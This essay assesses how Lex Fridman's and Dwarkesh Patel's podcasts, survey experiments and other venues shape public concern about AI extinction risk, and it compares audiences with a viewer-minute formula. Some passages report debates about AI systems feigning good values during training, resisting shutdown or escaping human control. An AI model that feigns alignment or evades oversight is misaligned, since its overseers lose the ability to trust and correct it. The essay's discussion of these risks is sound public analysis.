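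In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the experiment with 350 Americans in seven groups of 50. Each group saw one news item. The share of participants whose awareness rose ranged from about 30 percent for the two Fox News items to 52 percent for one from The Economist. None of the items was a podcast, but several featured Fridman's guests. Yudkowsky's Time article raised awareness in 48 percent of its group and increased the estimated chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. A second Time article, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, raised that estimate by about four points.

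Neither summary reports a control group that answered the same questions without seeing the item. Participants who read a warning about AI and then answer the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. The April study measured only short-term effects. The samples came from Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants, and Peter Wildeford warned in a comment on Otto's post that its users are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory found larger effects for outlets that participants trusted, and participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Fridman's regular audience presumably trusts him more than strangers would, so it is unclear whether this finding suggests a larger or smaller effect for his show.

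An Oxford master's student who posts as Johanna did include a control group, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read either nothing or one of three articles on AI risk, written in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised the share of people who called existential risk from AI "extremely high" from two to nine percent. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Johanna urges caution because the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Random assignment still makes the dissertation better evidence than the Observatory's studies for the claim that a warning can change what people say right after reading it.

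The closest test of a long spoken argument took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from academics and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's objections, similar to one Fridman raised with Yudkowsky, was that systems trained on human writing might understand human values more easily.

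Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
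|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If Fridman's show works as Soares's Harvard talk did, his AI-risk episodes would have had most effect on regular listeners who came for other subjects and knew little about AI. (The fall among experts means little, since only two people changed their answers.) But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already about three times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey before the talk began. There was no control group, Soares was studying his own talk's effect, and people answered on the spot. Also, few podcast listeners hear the whole argument in one sitting with a well-prepared questioner.

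### Awareness and political action

Greater awareness may not lead to political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent extinction warnings failed to mobilize the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letter and other well-publicized warnings. The paper offers three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

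In October 2025 the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. This method only ranks messages against one another, so the ones about existential risk may still persuade some people. A short message also can't explain why a capable AI might resist being switched off, while a three-hour interview can. The later jump to 34 percent in the Observatory's survey weakens the paper's claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, but it is much easier for people to name a danger in a survey than to campaign about it.

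Trippenbach and colleagues make an exception for people already working on AI safety, who did act on early warnings of mortal danger. Even if such people are rare, a show with millions of listeners could reach many of them. It might then influence who works on AI safety while having little effect on national opinion.

### Press, officials and newcomers

News organizations pay attention to the podcast. Fortune published a story about Fridman's interview with Jeff Bezos within a day, *Jeff Bezos says Elon Musk's SpaceX will be successful 'for sure'* (Mollman, 2023). Two weeks later it did the same with his interview of Guillaume Verdon, a leader of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible (Fortune, 2023). The second story, however, was about billionaires and space, and it quoted Verdon's remark "I'm for billionaires". Press coverage can spread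 a guest's most quotable remark without the guest's argument about AI.

Reporters sometimes also examine claims that Fridman doesn't question. After the Netanyahu interview, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz ran an article criticizing both the prime minister's claims and Fridman's failure to challenge them. This helps people who read the article, but many listeners won't read it.

Evidence of influence on officials is much weaker. Politicians value the show as a way to reach voters, but that doesn't mean they learn about AI from it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a legislator or regulator citing one of its AI episodes as a reason for a policy.

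Evidence that the podcast draws newcomers to AI safety is mostly anecdotal. Some people, such as the podcast listener who joined the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's episode, went from the show to places where researchers debate the argument. No published survey seems to show how many others did. Even a good survey would depend on people's memories, and someone who became interested in spring 2023 could easily have met the same argument on the podcast, in Time and in the news within a week.

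## How it compares with Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and other long-form venues

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a smaller interview podcast that focuses on AI. He started it in 2020, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and originally called it The Lunar Society. He also interviews historians and economists, but many of his guests build or fund AI, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO. In 2025 he and Gavin Leech published *The Scaling Era*, a book drawn mostly from his AI interviews.

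### Patel's audience

Patel's YouTube channel had 1.4 million subscribers on 4 September 2026, according to CreatorDB's *Dwarkeshpatel* (2026), a little over a quarter of Fridman's total. But journalists rate Patel's standing in the AI world highly. In March 2024 The New Yorker described his show as "to the doomer crowd what The Joe Rogan Experience is to jujitsu bros" (doomers are people who expect AI to end in disaster). A year later The Economist called him "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster", which suggests a following in the industry beyond doomers.

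Patel's own figures support this. According to *Sponsor the podcast*, a Dwarkesh Podcast page for advertisers, 18.9 percent of his audience founded the company they work for, 23.6 percent work at a startup, and 18.8 percent plan to work in AI. An older sponsor page put engineers at 40.8 percent, researchers at 24.3 percent and chief executives at 14.5 percent, with some overlap. Patel has an obvious reason to make his listeners look valuable, and many of those chief executives may run very small companies.

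The advertisements are a useful check on who listens to each show. In Patel's episode of 27 November 2026, Nvidia and the trading firm Jane Street invited listeners to an event at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The invitation makes sense only if a fair number of them were going to the conference. The sponsors of Fridman's Yudkowsky episode were a cloud-hosting company, a seller of macadamia nuts and a blood-testing service, which suggests a broader audience with some programmers in it.

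### Three interviews with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky gave long interviews to Bankless, Fridman and Patel within seven weeks in early 2023. He made much the same case each time, so the differences come largely from the hosts and their audiences.

| Show | Released | Length | Recorded views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless | 20 February 2023 | 1 hour 38 minutes | 294,537 |
| Fridman | 30 March 2023 | 3 hours 23 minutes | 1.8 million |
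| Patel | 6 April 2023 | 4 hours 3 minutes | 135,400 |

Fridman's episode had about six times as many YouTube views as Bankless's and 13 times as many as Patel's. These ratios give only a rough idea of scale, because the view counts are undated and leave out audio listeners. The Bankless count comes from a saved copy of its YouTube page, and the other two come from Glasp.

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors. For their 2023 episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, they had planned to start with ChatGPT and work through an agenda, but they abandoned it when they realized how bleak Yudkowsky's view was. They asked questions a newcomer would ask, such as whether ChatGPT itself was dangerous (Yudkowsky said it wasn't) and why an AI couldn't behave like a gentle parent or ignore people as people mostly ignore ants.

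Yudkowsky adapted his answers for an audience of investors. Investors know they usually can't outguess a market price, so he asked them to imagine an AI with that advantage over humanity in everything. The hosts had little to say against this. Adams admitted in the introduction that he wanted to refute some of it but didn't know enough to, and that both hosts had been caught unprepared.

The Bankless hosts made up for this after the first episode. In a second session, transcribed in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, they asked why people couldn't get AI systems to help solve alignment. Bankless later gave a full episode to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that Yudkowsky was wrong.

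Fridman knew more about the subject than the Bankless hosts, but he soon dropped his best objection, that a system trained on human writing might become somewhat human.

Patel raised the same objection and got nearly the same reply about acting, but he countered that a child whose parents tell him to be nice will probably become nice rather than keep up an act for 20 years. Yudkowsky answered that his own parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew and that he had only learned to pretend. Patel then made a more technical argument, that training tends to favor simpler solutions and a system that is what it appears to be is simpler than one putting on an act. Yudkowsky said that developers train a language model to predict everyone on the internet, not to be one person, so it has to keep switching between characters, which no human does.

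Patel next asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds. Yudkowsky conceded that it might make success ten times more likely, but said this hardly helped when the chance was close to zero. Patel objected that being wary is different from having no hope. By then they had reached their underlying disagreement about how much anyone can infer about a system's goals from its training.

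In his description of the episode, Patel directs listeners to a 69-minute stretch where he goes through his main reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. He argued that alignment might be easy, since people had put so little effort into it, and that progress might be slow enough for humans to keep AI in check for a while. Yudkowsky asked what people would do with that time, if it lasted a year, to avoid dying the year after.

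Some of Patel's points were weak. When asked for a goal that would lead an AI to keep humanity flourishing, he suggested that it might keep people as zoo animals, then took it back. He also conceded a point about how strange the future will be in any case. But his persistence got Yudkowsky to explain where he saw some hope. Yudkowsky thought there was a more than ten percent chance that AI could safely help people enhance their own intelligence if humanity went about it in just the right way, but he did not expect humanity to try. His pessimism therefore depended on what people would choose to do as well as on the technical problem.

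Patel's interview is the best of the three for someone who wants to test the argument. It is probably also the hardest for a beginner to follow, because Patel and Yudkowsky use terms such as "loss function" and "stochastic gradient descent" without explaining them.

### Patel's show in November 2026

Patel now argues for a position of his own. He had long been a skeptic by Silicon Valley standards, holding that AI models were much less useful than they looked because they couldn't learn on the job. In November 2026 he published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, and said he expected superintelligence by 2030. He then answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

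Three days later, on 27 November, he had Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debate the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

Patel began by asking each guest to explain his own estimate, and the reason for the gap emerged almost at once. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to fully automate their research, most likely in 2027, and progress to accelerate greatly as a result. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers can achieve so much with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Patel also introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably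 lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slowed down substantially.

The guests agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a plan for either outcome. They disagreed about whether the good behavior of current AI systems is evidence that far more powerful ones will treat people well. Fridman and Patel had asked Yudkowsky an earlier version of this question in 2023.

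Fridman usually interviews opponents in separate episodes. With both in the room, the host doesn't need to know every counterargument.

### Larger and more specialized shows

Fridman's audience is much larger than Patel's but much smaller than those of the biggest interview shows. *The Diary of a CEO* had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on 2 November 2026, according to a press release for the show on Podnews, *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026). It had gained over seven million that year, more than Fridman's channel has in total. In June 2025 its host, Steven Bartlett, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google and now warns that AI could take control from people.

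Joe Rogan had 21.2 million subscribers by mid-November, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026). Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) places him third by subscribers but second in YouTube's annual list, which counts only viewing time in the United States. Yampolskiy argued on Rogan's show in July 2025 that AI is uncontrollable, a year after making the same argument on Fridman's.

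Ezra Klein's New York Times show matters more for who listens than for how many. The New Yorker's 2024 comparison linked it with "Park Slope liberals" (Park Slope is a wealthy part of Brooklyn), and it usually covers politics and policy. Klein interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025. Bankless had interviewed Yudkowsky before Fridman did, and much larger shows have since invited similar guests, so Fridman no longer has a special role, if he ever did, in bringing warnings about extinction to the general public.

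Other podcasts serve people who are already interested in AI. Nathan Labenz's *Cognitive Revolution* covers AI in technical detail and had earned about $500,000 from sponsors and YouTube by September 2025. It has also carried another podcast's interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. The *80,000 Hours Podcast*, run by a career-advice charity, featured Buck Shlegeris in April 2025 on how to use AI systems safely even if they try to escape human control. On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira debates people who think he is too worried about extinction, including Hanson in 2024.

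### How long people watch

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), proposed a way to compare such different audiences. Both help direct money to AI safety projects through the funding platform Manifund, and they wanted to know which videos achieve most per dollar. Their measure is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

**views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message**

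The first three terms give viewer-minutes, the total time people spend watching. Based on conversations with creators, Abramovitch and Chen usually assumed that the average view covers 33 percent of a video, but they used creators' own data where they could get it.

Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky is 203 minutes long, so at that share the average view would last 67 minutes, and a million views would total about 1.1 million hours. But Michaël Trazzi, who makes the AI podcast *The Inside View*, replied that the average view of his most-watched podcast episodes covers only 12 percent of the episode, compared with about 40 percent for a good 12-minute video. At 12 percent, the average view of the Yudkowsky interview would last 24 minutes, and a million views would total about 400,000 hours.

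In Fridman's Yudkowsky episode, the chapter on alignment starts at 52 minutes and the one on how AI might kill people at 95. A viewer who starts at the beginning and stays for 24 minutes misses both, and one who stays for 67 minutes hears only some of the first. (An average hides a lot of variation, of course. Some people finish the episode, many leave almost immediately, and others skip to the chapter they want.)

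Long episodes can still accumulate a lot of viewing time. The Yudkowsky interview, with 1.8 million views, has an estimated 0.7 to 2 million hours of viewing. A dramatized explainer of "AI 2027" from 80,000 Hours had 8.9 million views by December 2025 but about 1.4 million hours, because it is much shorter and viewers watched 29 percent of it on average. Fridman's episode may therefore have more total viewing time, even though the explainer reached far more people.

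### Who is watching, and who decides

The last three terms of the formula are judgments. Audience quality is 1 for a random person and higher for someone who has more influence, has more resources or has yet to choose a career. Abramovitch and Chen expected most scores to fall between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well it comes across. The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, is set at 1. "Alignment" means the rater's agreement with the message, not the control of AI, and ranges from 1 for exactly what the rater wants people to hear to −1 for the opposite.

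A small show can score higher than a large one on this measure. The example below uses the recorded views of the two Yudkowsky interviews and assumes people watched a third of each. The quality scores are invented.

| | Fridman | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.8 million | 135,400 |
| Length in minutes | 203 | 243 |
| Share watched | 33% | 33% |
| **Viewer-minutes** | **121 million** | **10.9 million** |
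| Audience quality | 2 | 12 |
| Fidelity of message | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alignment of message | 1 | 1 |
| **Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes** | **60 million** | **65 million** |

Patel comes out slightly ahead of Fridman with a thirteenth of the views. But that result depends on giving Patel's audience a 12, the score Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience. They gave other technical podcasts a 6, and with that score Patel's total falls to about 33 million, little more than half of Fridman's. A rater who agrees with Andreessen would give Yudkowsky's message a negative score, so each extra listener would lower the total.

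Choosing the scores is hard even for people who know the field. Miles's high score came partly from an informal survey of about 50 people, most of whom Abramovitch met at social events and a shared workspace in San Francisco. All of them mentioned Miles first, which Trazzi thought mainly showed that Miles had been making such videos for longest. Trazzi also objected to the combined score of 0.2 for his own channel, where an interview with Miles is one of the most popular videos. He later gave himself 2.7, more than 13 times as much. He has an interest in the result, but so does anyone who makes these videos. 80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos was worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website.

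Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether to include Patel in the comparison. Chen was in favor because Patel reaches important people. Abramovitch thought very few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety, and noted that nobody in the survey had named him. The survey result is weak evidence about Patel's influence, since the question was about AI safety YouTubers and he doesn't present himself as one. Abramovitch did cite Jane Street's advertising on the show as a sign of a very valuable audience. Scoring individual episodes would largely avoid the dispute. It would also be fairer to Fridman, since both hosts publish interviews unrelated to AI risk, such as Fridman's about Vikings and guitars and Patel's about history.

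### Watching and acting

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi mainly argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. His example was a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their elected representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believed that a video from the larger channel Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

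Another critic, Michael Dickens, suspected that the hundredth minute matters much less to a viewer than the first. If so, the formula greatly overrates long podcasts. Abramovitch replied that people seldom act on a one-minute clip, and that longer works are more likely to change what they do. Both could be right, since the first hour with Yudkowsky may matter more than any clip, and the fourth may add very little.

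Fridman's Yudkowsky episode would probably do badly by Trazzi's standard, because its page links to Yudkowsky's essays and to LessWrong but not to any petition or campaign. But Trazzi accepted that counting immediate actions could be shortsighted, since a career change may take years and begin with a video that doesn't call on viewers to act. He himself first heard about "AI 2027" in Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, then read the scenario, and understood it better after watching two videos about it. Someone counting actions would probably credit only the last of these encounters.
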